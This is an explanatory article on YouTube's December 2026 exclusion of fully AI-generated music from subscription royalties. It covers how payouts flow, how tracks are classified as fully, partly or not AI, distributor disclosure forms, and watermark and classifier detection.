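# YouTube's December 2026 exclusion of fully AI-generated music from subscription royalties

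## What YouTube changed and how subscription money reaches musicians

YouTube announced on 4 December 2026 that it was excluding fully AI-generated music from the royalties it pays out of its two subscriptions, YouTube Music and YouTube Premium. YouTube Music streams songs and albums. YouTube Premium removes advertising from YouTube, adds background playback and offline downloads, and includes YouTube Music without advertisements (Rijo, *Explaining YouTube Premium*, 2026). Excluded tracks stay on YouTube and can still earn advertising revenue.

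Only fully AI tracks lose subscription royalties. A fully AI track is a recording produced entirely by an AI music generator, a system such as Suno or Google's own Lyria that turns a text prompt or other input into finished audio. It still counts as fully AI if a person refined it with several prompts. A partly AI track, which combines generated material with human performance or other human-made parts, keeps its subscription royalties.

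### The announcement of 4 December

Waleed Diab, YouTube's global head of recorded music business development, announced the change to subscription payouts in a post on the company's blog, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (2026). He also presented a tool that detects AI imitations of singing voices and a change to what YouTube recommends.

Diab wrote that the money fans pay for a music subscription should benefit the people who make the music, and that YouTube was therefore "currently rolling out changes to exclude tracks that are fully AI from subscription payouts". He said this "keeps more of what fans pay going to human artists".

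The post contains no start date and no definition of "fully AI", as Pritchard (2026) pointed out in *YouTube Cuts Fully AI-Generated Music From Subscription Payouts*. It also lacks a completion date and any explanation of how the change will appear on individual royalty statements, according to GeekRadar's *YouTube is cutting fully AI-generated music out of subscription payouts* (2026). For a definition, reporters have turned to YouTube's separate instructions for music partners, which classify recordings as fully generated, partly generated or free of generative material. Using those instructions to interpret the payout rule is reasonable, but the two sentences on payouts do not refer to them.

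Press accounts also differ on the timing. Boles (2026), in *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts*, wrote that YouTube "will stop" paying. A day later Constantin (2026), in *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*, wrote that it "has stopped". Diab's own phrase supports the reading that the change was under way on 4 December but, as far as anyone outside YouTube could tell, unfinished. Artists and distributors reading royalty statements for December 2026 therefore cannot assume that the exclusion covered the whole month or reached every fully AI track on the same day.

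### From the subscription fee to the musician

Music gets onto YouTube either as a delivered release or as an ordinary video. Record labels deliver releases directly. Artists without a label usually pay a distributor, a company such as DistroKid that sends recordings to many streaming services and passes on the royalties. The label or distributor sends the audio, the cover art and structured delivery metadata, such as the title, the performers and the owner of the rights. YouTube uses these to build the entry that listeners find under the artist's name in YouTube Music. The metadata can also include a declaration of AI use.

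Anyone with an account can upload a song as an ordinary video. To earn from it, the uploader has to belong to the YouTube Partner Program, which gives members a share of advertising and subscription revenue, according to The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos* (2026).

Many ordinary uploads contain somebody else's music, and YouTube built Content ID nearly twenty years ago to handle them. Rights holders supply reference copies of their recordings, and the system compares new uploads with them. When it finds a match, the rights holder can block the video, leave it up and track its viewership, or collect the money it earns. Diab credited Content ID with turning one of the music industry's biggest worries into a new way to get paid. Payment figures support this. In *$4 billion paid to the music industry in last 12 months*, YouTube reported in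 2021 that it had paid the industry more than $4 billion over twelve months, 30% of which came from user-generated content.

The money for these payments comes from advertising and subscriptions. When someone without a subscription plays a song, advertisers pay to appear beside it, and the rights holder receives a share of that money. Subscribers see no advertisements, so YouTube instead sets aside part of their fees for music rights holders. The December rule applies only to this subscription pool.

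Streaming services commonly divide such a pool pro rata, in proportion to each track's share of all eligible plays. A label whose recordings account for a tenth of those plays receives a tenth of the money. The size of the pool depends on how many people subscribe and what they pay, and extra listening does not enlarge it. Every play of a fully AI track therefore lowers the share of every other recording, unless that track also brought in a new subscriber. Advertising revenue can grow with listening, because an additional play can carry an additional advertisement.

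Diab told Axios that fully AI music cannot draw from the shared pool that pays human artists, as Flynn (2026) reports in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*. He did not give Flynn a formula, and the exact terms are in confidential contracts between YouTube and the rights holders. But his promise that more of the fees will go to human artists implies that the share fully AI tracks used to receive will go to the remaining recordings rather than to YouTube.

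The pool goes to rights holders, who then pay musicians. A label pays its artists the percentage set in their contracts, often only after recovering their advances. A distributor passes royalties on after taking its fee or commission. Songwriters receive their share through music publishers and collecting societies, because the rights in a composition are separate from the rights in a recording of it. The change will therefore affect what the "human artists" in Diab's sentence earn only to the extent that these intermediaries pass it on.

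"Subscription payouts" could mean only the royalties on delivered releases, or it could also include the subscription revenue that Partner Program members receive. The difference matters to anyone who posts generated songs as ordinary videos. GeekRadar, citing Variety, reports that the change covers streams by both YouTube Music and YouTube Premium subscribers. This favours the wider reading but doesn't settle the question, because Premium subscribers can play delivered releases as well as home-made videos.

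### How much money is involved

YouTube says it paid the music industry more than $8 billion between July 2024 and June 2025, about twice the sum it reported in 2021. Lyor Cohen, its global head of music, presented the figure at a conference in Miami in October 2025, and YouTube repeated it the next day in *$8 Billion* (2025).

The $8 billion often quoted in reports of the December rule covers both advertising and subscriptions, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube’s ‘twin engine of ads and subscriptions is firing on all cylinders’*, and Cohen's announcement did not split the two. Houghton (2026), in *YouTube Cuts AI Music Royalties, Adds Voice Clone Detector*, introduces the figure as a measure of YouTube's "royalty pool", but the rule excludes fully AI tracks only from the subscription part, whose size cannot be calculated from the total. The money went to rights holders, according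 to Music Week's *YouTube paid out $8 billion to the music industry*, so the total includes whatever labels, publishers and distributors kept and does not measure artists' income.

The number of subscribers also comes from the company. In its quarterly report of October 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent, put YouTube Music and YouTube Premium together at more than 150 million subscribers. That count includes people on free trials, as Keys (2026) notes in *YouTube ad revenue grows, but slows, during Alphabet's Q3*. Schwarzkopp (2026) cites the same report in *YouTube hat nun 150 Millionen zahlende Nutzer:innen*, but the German headline wrongly describes them all as paying users.

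Dividing the $8 billion by the 150 million would not show what a subscriber contributes to music, because the $8 billion includes advertising money and the two figures come from different periods. YouTube had passed 125 million subscribers, including trials, by March 2025, according to Google's *A new milestone for YouTube Music and Premium* (2025), and it was still giving that number in October 2025. YouTube has yet to report its music payments for the period in which it had 150 million subscribers.

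According to the same October 2025 announcement, more than 2 billion logged-in people watched music videos each month. Only about 125 million people subscribed, so most of that audience generated revenue through advertising rather than subscriptions. Under the new rule, fully AI-generated tracks can still earn advertising revenue.

### Why YouTube acted

Diab explained the decision in an interview with Anna Nicolaou of the Financial Times, which Constantin relays. He said YouTube had noticed "a huge influx" of "low-effort music", and that it "was pulling market share and money away from human artists". The newspaper also reported that music executives had lobbied YouTube for months to drop fully AI songs from subscription payouts, and had pressed Spotify to do the same. Houghton reports that all three major label groups (Universal, Sony and Warner) were among those who lobbied.

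In the same interview, Diab said the financial effect on artists so far was not significant. That is hard to reconcile with his statement that the influx of AI music was pulling money away from them. He also declined to say how much AI music YouTube holds, a figure that might explain how both statements could be true.

They can be reconciled in principle. Uploads can surge without much listening, and under pro-rata division a track that nobody plays takes nothing from the pool. When people do play such tracks, the loss spreads over so many recordings that a single musician might never notice it. YouTube may have preferred to act while the sums were small, before many uploaders came to depend on them. If so, the rule is a precaution, and Diab's complaint about money leaving human artists describes where things were heading more than what had already happened to their incomes. The phrase "not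 significant" deserves more weight in judging what the rule is worth to musicians today, because it is the less convenient thing for a company to admit while announcing a remedy.

The lobbying helps to explain why YouTube acted anyway. The major labels control much of the catalogue that subscribers pay to hear, so YouTube has reason to keep them content whatever the present losses. The labels also gain directly from any rule that removes competing recordings from a shared pool, so they would have had reason to ask for the exclusion even if generated music had taken very little from anyone. Their argument may still be right, and the reporting does not show that their pressure decided the matter.

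Diab told Axios that because YouTube grew out of videos its users uploaded, it is reluctant to ban whole categories of content that might find an audience. "Our philosophy is not to de-platform or remove content entirely," he said. He was also careful to protect musicians who work with AI generators, saying that nobody should lose revenue or their place in recommendations for using Google's Lyria to assist their creativity. Google has a commercial interest in distinguishing assisted work from fully AI-generated music, because it offers a music generator and also runs a service where people release what they make with it.

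### Voice imitations and recommendations

Alongside the payout rule, YouTube began releasing vocal likeness detection, a tool that looks for AI-generated imitations of a singer's voice. It protects only artists who opt in, either themselves or through representatives. The tool scans YouTube automatically, and when it finds a match, the artist can request removal or leave the upload alone. Diab wrote that the release was starting that day, and GeekRadar found no date for full access. The tool extends one that YouTube launched in October 2025 to find AI-generated videos of a person's face, and it has the backing of Sony, Universal and Warner, according to Boles. Diab describes it as a successor to Content ID in spirit, but Content ID lets a rights holder collect the revenue from a matching video, while artists cannot yet earn anything from the imitations that the new tool finds. Diab told Flynn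 that "control and choice" had to come first and might "lead to future opportunities".

Sounding like a particular singer has no bearing on whether a track is fully AI. In one of GeekRadar's two examples, a generated instrumental loses its subscription royalties even though it imitates nobody's voice. In the other, a partly AI song may contain a recognisable imitation of a participating singer. It keeps its subscription royalties while it remains online, but the singer can ask YouTube to take it down. The singer can also request the removal of a fully AI song in their voice, but that song earns no subscription royalties even if they leave it up. Neither measure affects a human impressionist, since the tool searches for AI-generated voices and the payout rule concerns fully generated recordings.

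The change to recommendations was already in progress when Diab wrote. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, had made tackling low-quality AI content a priority at the start of 2026, and Flynn reports that YouTube has been recommending low-quality AI-generated music less on both YouTube and YouTube Music. Stereogum's *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music* (2026) conflates this change with the payout rule, presenting the exclusion as YouTube's way to "reduce the spread of low quality tracks generated by AI". GeekRadar connects that aim with recommendations, which fits better with Diab's interviews. Payouts depend on whether a generator produced the whole recording, however good the result, while recommendations depend on quality. Diab told Billboard, as Houghton relays, that the measure mainly targets spam and that fully AI songs with a creative new format can still appear on YouTube Music's editorial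 playlists. A fully AI track that YouTube judges low-quality will reach fewer listeners, and so will earn less of the advertising money that the payout rule still allows it.

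## Deciding whether a track counts as fully AI

Reporters have interpreted "fully AI" using the instructions for music partners on a Google Help page (answer 17124251). According to Houghton, YouTube names its three categories Fully Gen AI, Partly Gen AI and No Gen AI. YouTube Music introduced them in October 2026 to disclose AI use, two months before Diab announced the payout rule.

### YouTube's examples

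GeekRadar reports five examples from the page. A track generated whole is fully AI, however many prompts went into refining it. If an artist sings and plays over generated strings, the track is partly AI. Correcting a few notes of a recorded vocal with standard pitch correction falls under No Gen AI, as does automated mastering, the final adjustment of a recording's loudness and tone before release. YouTube counts a music video as partly generated if its pictures are generated but people performed all the audio.

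Whether a track stays in the No-AI category depends on if software supplied some of the music or only adjusted music that a person had already supplied. Pitch correction and mastering software can rely on machine learning, so using AI somewhere in the production can't be enough to move a track out of the category. In GeekRadar's example, turning down the bass in a live recording adjusts what somebody played, while asking a generator for a bass line adds new music.

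Many working musicians use AI without having it generate the whole recording. In a survey by the distributor Ditto Music, which Houghton cites, 47% of more than 5,000 independent artists used AI somewhere in their creative work. The figure does not separate artists who generate a string section from those who only master their songs automatically, so it does not show how many are in each group. But it supports Boles's suggestion that such widespread use helps explain why YouTube excluded only fully AI-generated music, since a rule against any AI use could have taken money from nearly half of the artists surveyed.

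### A procedure for placing a track

YouTube's examples can be turned into four questions about the finished recording:

1. Which voices, instruments and rhythm parts can a listener hear? Demos and guide vocals do not count if they are absent from the release.
2. Who or what produced each part? A part is human-made if a person sang, played or programmed it. It is generated if an AI music generator produced it, whatever the person typed or uploaded to get it.
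3. Did any software only adjust a part that already existed? Pitch correction and automated mastering leave the answer to question 2 unchanged.
4. What is left? If every part is generated, the track is fully AI. If generated and human-made parts are both present, it is partly AI. If no part is generated, it is a No-AI track, unless it comes with a generated video, in which case YouTube counts the submission as partly generated.

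The treatment of programmed parts in question 2 is an inference, since none of the five examples involves a synthesiser or a drum machine. The inference seems safe, because a person who programs a drum machine chooses every hit, and the machine creates nothing from a description. Loops bought from a sample library are harder to classify, because their status depends on how the supplier made them. A producer who uses only purchased loops could unknowingly make a track with no human-made sound if all the loops were AI-generated.

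The table applies the procedure to nine tracks. "Stated" means the case is one of YouTube's examples, "inferred" means the answer follows from those examples, and "unsettled" means the examples allow more than one answer.

| Track | Category | Subscription royalties | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generated song that a person refined over many prompts | Fully AI | Lost | Stated |
| An artist's own singing and instruments over generated strings | Partly AI | Kept | Stated |
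| A recorded vocal with a few corrected notes, or a human recording with automated mastering | No-AI | Kept | Stated |
| Human-performed audio with a generated video | Partly AI | Kept | Stated |
| Human lyrics that a generator sings and accompanies | Probably fully AI | Probably lost | Unsettled |
| A hummed melody that a generator turns into a full recording | Probably fully AI | Probably lost | Unsettled |
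| A human vocal converted to another voice, over instruments that people played | Partly AI | Kept | Inferred |
| Generated audio that a person cut up and rearranged by hand | Fully or partly AI | Uncertain | Unsettled |
| A generated song that musicians learned and recorded themselves | No-AI or partly AI | Kept | Inferred |

The royalties column assumes that the disclosure categories decide payment. YouTube has not confirmed this, although the evidence for it is fairly good.

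### Human lyrics with a generated performance

Suppose a songwriter spends a month writing lyrics, pastes them into Suno and asks for a slow country ballad. Suno generates the melody, vocals and all the instrumental parts. The songwriter tries twenty versions, picks one and sends it to a distributor without changing it.

This track counts as fully AI under the procedure because Suno produced every sound in it. The twenty attempts don't change that, since YouTube's example shows that refining a track through prompts doesn't stop it from counting as fully AI. But a person wrote the lyrics, so whether a generator "entirely" produced the track depends on whether YouTube means the recording or the song.

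Houghton's account is the most favorable to the songwriter. It lists songwriting, along with vocals and instruments, as a human contribution that keeps a track eligible when an artist combines it with assistive AI tools. Constantin also writes that musicians keep their subscription royalties when AI helps them with writing or production. According to Boles, a track is affected only if AI generated all of it, so a songwriter could fairly argue that a track with human-written lyrics is not affected.

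On a closer look, these accounts offer less support. Constantin describes AI that helps a musician, while in this case the songwriter supplied one part of the song and Suno did the rest. Boles's example of a songwriter outside the rule is one who uses a model to sketch a melody, which suggests that the songwriter then makes the record. Even Houghton's sentence depends on the word "assistive", and a system that composes, sings and plays a whole song is hardly assisting. Houghton does not quote YouTube on songwriting either, and none of the examples GeekRadar relays shows writing alone keeping a track out of the fully AI category.

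The generous reading would also be hard to enforce. Human and chatbot lyrics can sound the same once a generator sings them. If human words were enough, an uploader could claim to have written the lyrics of any generated song, and YouTube could not test the claim by analysing the audio. The exclusion would then cover little more than instrumentals and songs whose uploaders admitted to using a chatbot. YouTube is unlikely to have intended that, since it was trying to curb a flood of low-effort music.

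The songwriter still has a reasonable complaint, because someone who writes a song's words is surely one of the "people who make the music" whom Diab wanted subscription money to benefit. Diab did not say whether excluding a track removes the songwriter's separate share along with the recording owner's. If it does, a lyricist could lose income because of how someone else chose to record the words.

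Apple Music has one AI disclosure tag for the track and another for the composition, which covers both lyrics and melody, according to The Decoder's *Apple puts AI disclosure responsibility on labels and distributors*. If a person wrote the words and tune and a generator performed them, a label could tag only the track. YouTube's three categories, as GeekRadar and Houghton describe them, offer no obvious way to declare that combination.

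The strict reading is therefore more likely, though YouTube could settle the question by adding an example to its Help page. Until then, a songwriter in this position cannot count on subscription royalties. Singing the words over the generated backing would remove most of the doubt, because the track would then resemble YouTube's example of an artist performing over generated strings.

### Other ways of dividing the work

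A hummed melody raises much the same difficulty as a lyric. If someone uploads a hummed tune and a generator returns a full arrangement with a different lead voice, the tune and the original performance are human, but the finished recording doesn't include the hum. The hum served as an input, like a prompt, which points to fully AI. The case is weaker than for text prompts, because YouTube's example concerns prompting and a tune determines far more of the result than a description such as "sad piano song". If the producer keeps the hum in the mix, the recording contains a human performance and the track is partly AI.

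In voice conversion, a person sings the whole song and software replaces the sound of their voice with another, keeping the melody, timing and much of the phrasing. Like pitch correction, it alters something a person has already sung, but it supplies an entirely new voice, so declaring the track No-AI would be risky. If people played the instruments, the track is partly AI even if YouTube treats the converted vocal as wholly generated. If the instruments were generated, the answer is much less certain, because a person sang the whole song but software produced every sound in the recording.

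When someone edits generated audio by hand, the amount and kind of editing should matter. Trimming the introduction or turning down the drums probably leaves the track fully AI-generated. YouTube does not regard automated mastering as adding generated material to a human recording, and by the same reasoning a human engineer who masters a generated recording adds no human-made part. Cutting thirty generated clips into pieces and building a new song from them is closer to composition, because the producer decides the structure and often the rhythm and harmony. But every sound comes from a generator, and none of YouTube's examples shows whether arrangement counts as a human-made part.

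Musicians who learn a generated song and record it themselves are much safer, because people produced every sound. Their track counts as No-AI if YouTube looks only at the recording, and as partly AI if it also considers who wrote the music. The track keeps its subscription royalties either way, which fits Constantin's statement about musicians who use AI to help write songs.

Under the strict reading, a band's recording of an AI-generated song earns subscription money, but an AI-generated recording of a song written by a person does not, which favours performers over writers. YouTube could avoid this imbalance by taking composition into account, but it would have to do so consistently. If AI composition makes a band's recording partly AI, human composition should make an AI-generated recording only partly AI. The lyricist with the country ballad would then have a much stronger claim.

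The examples also set no minimum for the human share. In YouTube's example of a partly AI track, the artist sings and plays instruments, and the generator adds only the strings. A generated song with one tambourine part played by a person has much less human work in it, but on the ordinary meaning of "entirely", it was not entirely generated, so it counts as partly AI and keeps all its royalties. Boles points out that uploaders therefore have an incentive to add a human vocal or a sampled instrument. YouTube could ignore token additions, but it would then need a threshold, and it has not published one.

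### Whether the categories decide who gets paid

Diab did not say in the announcement that YouTube will use the disclosure categories to decide subscription payouts. Boles wrote the next day that nobody had explained where "fully" ends and "assisted" begins, or who decides. So a distributor that classifies a track correctly under the Help page's terms still cannot be certain how YouTube will treat it when dividing the subscription pool.

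The best evidence that the payout rule is linked to YouTube's disclosure categories is a Financial Times report, relayed by Constantin, that YouTube identifies fully AI tracks using its own technology, disclosures and digital watermarks. If disclosures help identify the tracks that lose royalties, the definitions behind them must have some effect on which tracks those are. The wording and timing also suggest a link, because "tracks that are fully AI" closely matches the name of a category YouTube had introduced only two months earlier. Houghton presents the payout rule as building on the three categories, and GeekRadar describes it as adding a financial consequence to one of them. Both are journalists' interpretations, so they are weaker evidence than the report of how YouTube identifies the tracks.

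Before it introduced the music categories, YouTube had already made a similar distinction between fully AI-generated videos and videos that contain some AI. Creators can usually correct an AI disclosure that YouTube applied by mistake. But in its post on AI labels for videos, YouTube said the disclosure is permanent if the file's C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a file came from, indicates that it is fully generative AI. This policy concerns disclosure and has no stated effect on music royalties.

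Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos* quotes YouTube as saying that a disclosure label "alone" does not affect a video's eligibility to earn money. The statement was about video labels and came before the payout rule, so it does not rule out a link between disclosure and payment for music. But it is a reason not to assume that every AI disclosure on YouTube has financial consequences.

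YouTube's example of a generated video with human audio also suggests that its disclosure categories may not match its payout rule. If generated pictures can make a human recording partly AI, filmed pictures might make a generated song partly AI as well. If the payout rule followed the same categories, an uploader could keep the subscription royalties on a Suno track by adding filmed footage. But Diab wrote of excluding "tracks", and his stated aim was to direct money to the people who make music, so YouTube probably judges only the audio when it decides on payment. In that case, the upload could be disclosed as partly AI and still be excluded from the royalties.

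It makes the most sense to treat the three categories as the best available guide to payment and the procedure's answers as predictions. According to GeekRadar, YouTube can classify a track itself if the partner leaves the AI field blank, so doing so does not keep the track out of the fully AI category.

The label that listeners see is a poorer guide to whether a track counts as fully AI. According to *Hate AI songs?* (McNeal, 2026), YouTube Music labels songs that generative AI "primarily" created, for example when an artist used a model for the composition and the vocals. Flynn says the label applies when AI played a significant role. A song can meet either description and still contain a guitar part that a person played. It would then carry the AI label but keep its subscription royalties, because it is only partly AI.

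People who post songs as ordinary videos follow another disclosure rule. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose AI-made music when it is the main focus of a video. The requirement can apply whether AI created all or only part of the content, so a disclosure does not by itself show whether a song is fully or partly AI. If the payout rule extends to the subscription revenue of Partner Program members, YouTube will need another way to tell the two apart.

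### How the line compares with copyright

The US Copyright Office addressed a related question in the second part of its report on copyright and artificial intelligence, published in January 2025. It concluded that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the output of generally available AI systems to make the user its author. The Office reached the same conclusion about prompts revised many times, because the system still determines how the instructions become a finished work. It left open the possibility that future tools will give users enough control.

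YouTube and the Office agree about prompting. If someone refines a song over forty prompts, YouTube counts the track as fully AI and, in the Office's view, the person has no copyright in what the generator produced. They also agree that a person's own contribution still counts when AI assists. A singer who uses AI to correct a few notes keeps both the royalties and the copyright in the performance.

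The Copyright Office and YouTube differ on tracks that mix human and generated material. The Office considers each human contribution separately, case by case. A person can hold copyright in their own work where it remains perceptible in the output, and in a sufficiently creative selection, arrangement or modification of generated material. Everything else is unprotected. YouTube gives the whole track one category, which determines whether all of its subscription royalties continue or stop.

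A work can qualify for copyright and still lose its royalties. In the case of the country ballad, the songwriter owns the words, if they are original enough, and can object if another singer records them without permission. The melody and the recording came from Suno, so the songwriter has no copyright in those. The track probably earns nothing from YouTube subscriptions, because a human wrote the words but made none of the sounds. The same could happen to the song built from thirty generated clips. The producer may hold copyright in the arrangement, but YouTube may still find that a generator supplied everything in the recording.

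By contrast, the generated song with the tambourine keeps its full subscription royalties on a literal reading of YouTube's categories, but US copyright would cover at most the tambourine performance, and perhaps not even that if the part is too simple to count as original. Anyone could therefore copy the generated melody and backing without infringing the uploader's copyright.

The decisions differ because they serve different purposes. Copyright gives an author control over copying, so the Copyright Office has to establish which parts of a work the author created. YouTube is dividing money among recordings, and a single answer for each track is far easier to apply across a large catalogue. Diab's two sentences on payouts do not mention copyright. A copyright registration for the lyrics therefore does not prove that a track qualifies for subscription royalties, and receiving those royalties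 does not prove that the uploader owns the song.

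## Declaring AI use and how YouTube checks it

Suppose a singer records ten songs with an acoustic guitar, plays every part and puts the finished files through an automated mastering service. By YouTube's examples, all ten are No-AI tracks. But YouTube first learns about them from the singer's distributor, which may sort AI use into its own categories. YouTube can then add evidence from its own checks.

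### From the upload form to YouTube

*AI-Generated Content*, a customer guide from the distributor LabelGrid, says artists must declare AI use separately for the artwork, the recording and the composition, which includes the lyrics. Each declaration has four levels: no generative AI, minor assistance, material portions, and entirely generated. LabelGrid tells anyone who used an AI mastering service to choose "Minor AI assistance" for the recording, so the singer chooses that level.

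YouTube's three categories have no level for minor assistance, so LabelGrid sends that answer to YouTube Music as partial AI use, the next level up. As a result, it reports ten songs as partly AI that belong under No Gen AI, even though the singer answered honestly and followed the instructions.

The singer loses no money from the shift for now, because partly AI tracks still earn subscription royalties. It could matter if YouTube's own check also misclassified the recordings, since the singer would no longer have a clear declaration that a person made them. The singer should still answer as LabelGrid asks, because the company warns that inaccurate disclosures can lead to takedowns and advises against choosing "No generative AI" when in doubt.

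According to GeekRadar, a distributor can send YouTube the declaration through delivery metadata, a CSV template (a plain-text spreadsheet) or YouTube Studio, the website where partners and creators manage their uploads. Distributors with large catalogues generally automate this with Electronic Release Notification, a standard from the music-industry body DDEX for describing a release in a structured message that another company's software can process. YouTube supports versions 3.4 to 3.8 and 4.3.

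YouTube uses the audio, artwork and metadata to build an Art Track, a video that shows the cover while the recording plays. It creates a separate Art Track for each combination of ISRC (the recording's code), release identifier (such as a barcode number) and the partner that delivered the recording. A song released as a single and again on an album therefore has two, and a change of distributor can add more. An artist who finds a mistaken AI declaration should ask for a correction on every release that contains the recording.

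### How categories shift on the way

If an artist declares either the recording or the composition entirely AI-generated, LabelGrid does not deliver the track to YouTube Music, Content ID or several other services. The table compares LabelGrid's treatment of five tracks with YouTube's likely category for each.

| Track | Recording declaration at LabelGrid | Composition declaration at LabelGrid | Delivery to YouTube Music | YouTube's likely category |
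|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human song and performance, automated mastering | Minor assistance | None | Yes, as partial AI use | No-AI |
| Human song and performance over a generated beat | Material portions | None | Yes | Partly AI |
| Human recording and melody, some lyrics from ChatGPT | None | Minor or material | Yes, without the composition declaration | No-AI or partly AI |
| A band's own recording of a fully generated song | None | Entirely generated | No | No-AI or partly AI |
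| Human lyrics that a generator sings and accompanies | Entirely generated | Material portions | No | Probably fully AI |

The band in the fourth row should keep its subscription royalties under YouTube's rule because people played everything on the recording, but it cannot get the recording onto YouTube Music through LabelGrid. YouTube would let the fifth-row songwriter's track stay and earn advertising revenue without subscription royalties, but the songwriter loses that revenue too because LabelGrid does not deliver the track. LabelGrid keeps this restriction for YouTube Music even when a customer proves that they hold an exclusive licence to a generated recording.

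LabelGrid sends YouTube Music the declarations for the recording and the artwork but not the one for the composition, so YouTube isn't told that a human songwriter wrote the words. Apple Music's tags, which date from March according to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags*, can include that information.

The distributor ONErpm also has four levels but defines them differently. Its "AI-assisted" level covers mixing, mastering, noise reduction and suggestions from a model, as long as the artist remains the main creative decision-maker. Its "partially AI-generated" level covers tracks in which the artist edits, develops, selects or arranges generated material into a final composition. A track is fully AI-generated if it comes mainly from prompts, with minimal artistic input beyond the original command.

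An artist who generates twenty versions of a song, picks the best and rearranges its sections could reasonably choose ONErpm's "partially AI-generated" level, because that level includes selecting and arranging. YouTube's examples do not make clear how it would classify rearranged material, so the artist could answer ONErpm correctly and still lose the subscription royalties. ONErpm did not explain how it converts its four levels into YouTube's three.

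People can also overstate their AI use. LabelGrid describes a recording as entirely generated when AI was "the primary creative force behind the audio". Someone who adds a quiet guitar part to a generated song might therefore declare it entirely generated, although YouTube would probably count it as partly AI.

A recent Korean hit shows how hard the forms can be to answer. The Korea Daily's *AI Music* (2026) describes a song by the project Murmur that won first place on a broadcast music show in November. People planned the song and wrote the lyrics, and Suno supplied the melody and vocals. The newspaper takes "completely AI-generated" to mean that AI alone handled the whole process, including composition, arrangement and vocals. By that definition, whether the song qualifies depends on who arranged it. On ONErpm's scale, the answer depends on how much the people did with Suno's output. Under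 YouTube's examples, it depends on whether anybody performed a part that remains in the recording.

These differences would remain even if one distributor improved its wording. The industry has no common definition of AI music, according to Luminate's *How Music Streaming Services Are Managing AI Content*. Until it has one, an artist who changes distributors should answer the new form from scratch instead of copying the level chosen on the old one.

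The December rule also gave artists a stronger financial reason to hide full AI use from YouTube, because declaring it can now end a track's subscription royalties. When ONErpm introduced its form, it told artists that the declaration was "informational only" and would not affect royalties. Artists were therefore probably more candid in declarations made before December 2026 than in later ones.

LabelGrid already analyses the audio that customers send, and it blocks a release if the customer declared minor or material AI use but the recording looks generated. The customer can then change the declaration or ask LabelGrid's review team to examine the track. LabelGrid says it doesn't change the declaration itself because its check estimates how likely a recording is to be AI-generated, but cannot measure how much of it is.

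### The label in YouTube Music

Listeners see a much simpler version of all this. YouTube Music began adding its label for primarily AI-generated songs to the player on 14 October 2026, Li reported in *YouTube Music rolling out AI labels in the Now Playing screen* (2026). The label is an "AI" badge just below the song name. Tapping it opens a sheet headed "How this was made", according to KBY Technologies' *YouTube Excludes Fully AI Music From Subscription Payouts*.

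The sheet can show listeners the message "This audio was altered or fully generated using AI", according to McNeal. An artist can't tell from this message alone whether a track has lost its royalties, because it covers both recordings that a generator produced from start to finish and recordings that a person performed and software later altered.

The badge is still worth checking. If the singer with the guitar finds one on a song, the label is wrong, because automated mastering does not make a song primarily AI-generated. The cause could be the distributor's declaration or YouTube's detector, since YouTube uses both to decide which songs to label. The absence of a badge is weaker evidence because, as KBY Technologies points out, YouTube has given no date by which every qualifying song will have one.

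### What YouTube adds to the declaration

YouTube has the detection technology and digital watermarks that Constantin mentions, so it can reject a distributor's AI declaration or fill in a blank AI field.

Blank fields are probably most common among older recordings, because most of the catalogue arrived before YouTube Music had AI categories for distributors to fill in. Unless labels and distributors fill in the fields for millions of past releases, YouTube will have to judge these recordings by its own signals or leave them unclassified.

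Boles expects that distributors' metadata, labels and detector scores will sometimes conflict, and YouTube has not explained which of them prevails. A declaration of full AI use should be the easiest to accept, because an artist gives up money by making it. A declaration of partial use or none is in the artist's financial interest, so YouTube has most reason to rely on detection in these cases, although a false alarm also does the most harm in them.

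If creators consistently fail to disclose AI use in ordinary videos, YouTube may apply a label by hand, remove content or suspend them from the Partner Program. It has not announced equivalent penalties for distributors that misreport a recording.

### How watermarks and audio classifiers work

A watermark is a faint pattern that the developer of a music generator adds to its output. People cannot hear it, but software built to detect it can find it in a recording. Google, for example, adds a watermark called SynthID to music from Lyria. A human recording would match the pattern only by chance, so a well-designed watermark should produce very few false alarms.

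A watermark identifies only music from generators whose developers have added one and have given the streaming service a way to read it. A track without a detected watermark may therefore still be AI-generated.

A watermark is part of the sound, whereas C2PA metadata sits alongside the audio in the file.

An audio classifier can detect generated music without cooperation from the generator's developer. Engineers train a model to distinguish human-made recordings from generated ones, using many known examples of each. They usually first convert the recordings into spectrograms, which show how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. The trained model gives each new recording a score, and the streaming service chooses a threshold above which it treats a recording as generated. Lowering the threshold catches more generated music but also wrongly flags more human music.

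Music generators usually build sound from a compressed numerical representation, and converting those numbers back into audio leaves small regularities that microphones and instruments do not. A model can learn to recognise these regularities even in a song that a listener would take for human work, so the classifier does not have to judge whether a song sounds soulless or derivative.

Neither method directly shows whether a track is fully AI-generated, which is what decides the royalties. If an artist sings over strings from Lyria, the strings may carry a watermark even though the track is only partly AI-generated. A classifier may also detect strong traces of generation in the strings and give the whole song a high score. To apply its rule, YouTube has to establish that nothing in the recording is human-made, which is harder than establishing that some of it is generated. It could separate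 the voice from the instruments and test each, or score the song in short sections, but it has not said whether it does either. RouteNote's *youtube improves ai content labels* raises the same problem with YouTube's detector for videos, which the company has not fully explained.

### What detection studies have found

In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), Darius Afchar, Gabriel Meseguer-Brocal and Romain Hennequin of the streaming service Deezer trained classifiers to tell real recordings from copies passed through autoencoders, the kind of component that many music generators use to turn compressed data into sound. Because the originals and copies contained the same songs, the classifiers had to detect traces left by the autoencoders and could not rely on differences in genre or melody between real and generated music.

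The classifiers reached 99.8% accuracy, but that figure combines missed copies with false alarms on originals. If the test had equal numbers of copies and originals, the false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.4%. At 0.4%, a service would wrongly flag 4,000 of every million originals it screened.

The researchers cautioned against reading too much into the score. A classifier that did very well on the autoencoders it had trained on could fail on a different kind. Music services face this problem whenever a company releases a new generator, because accuracy on older systems gives little assurance about new ones. The test also left out mixed tracks. Each recording was either an original or a complete reconstruction, so the results do not show how a classifier would treat a human voice over generated strings.

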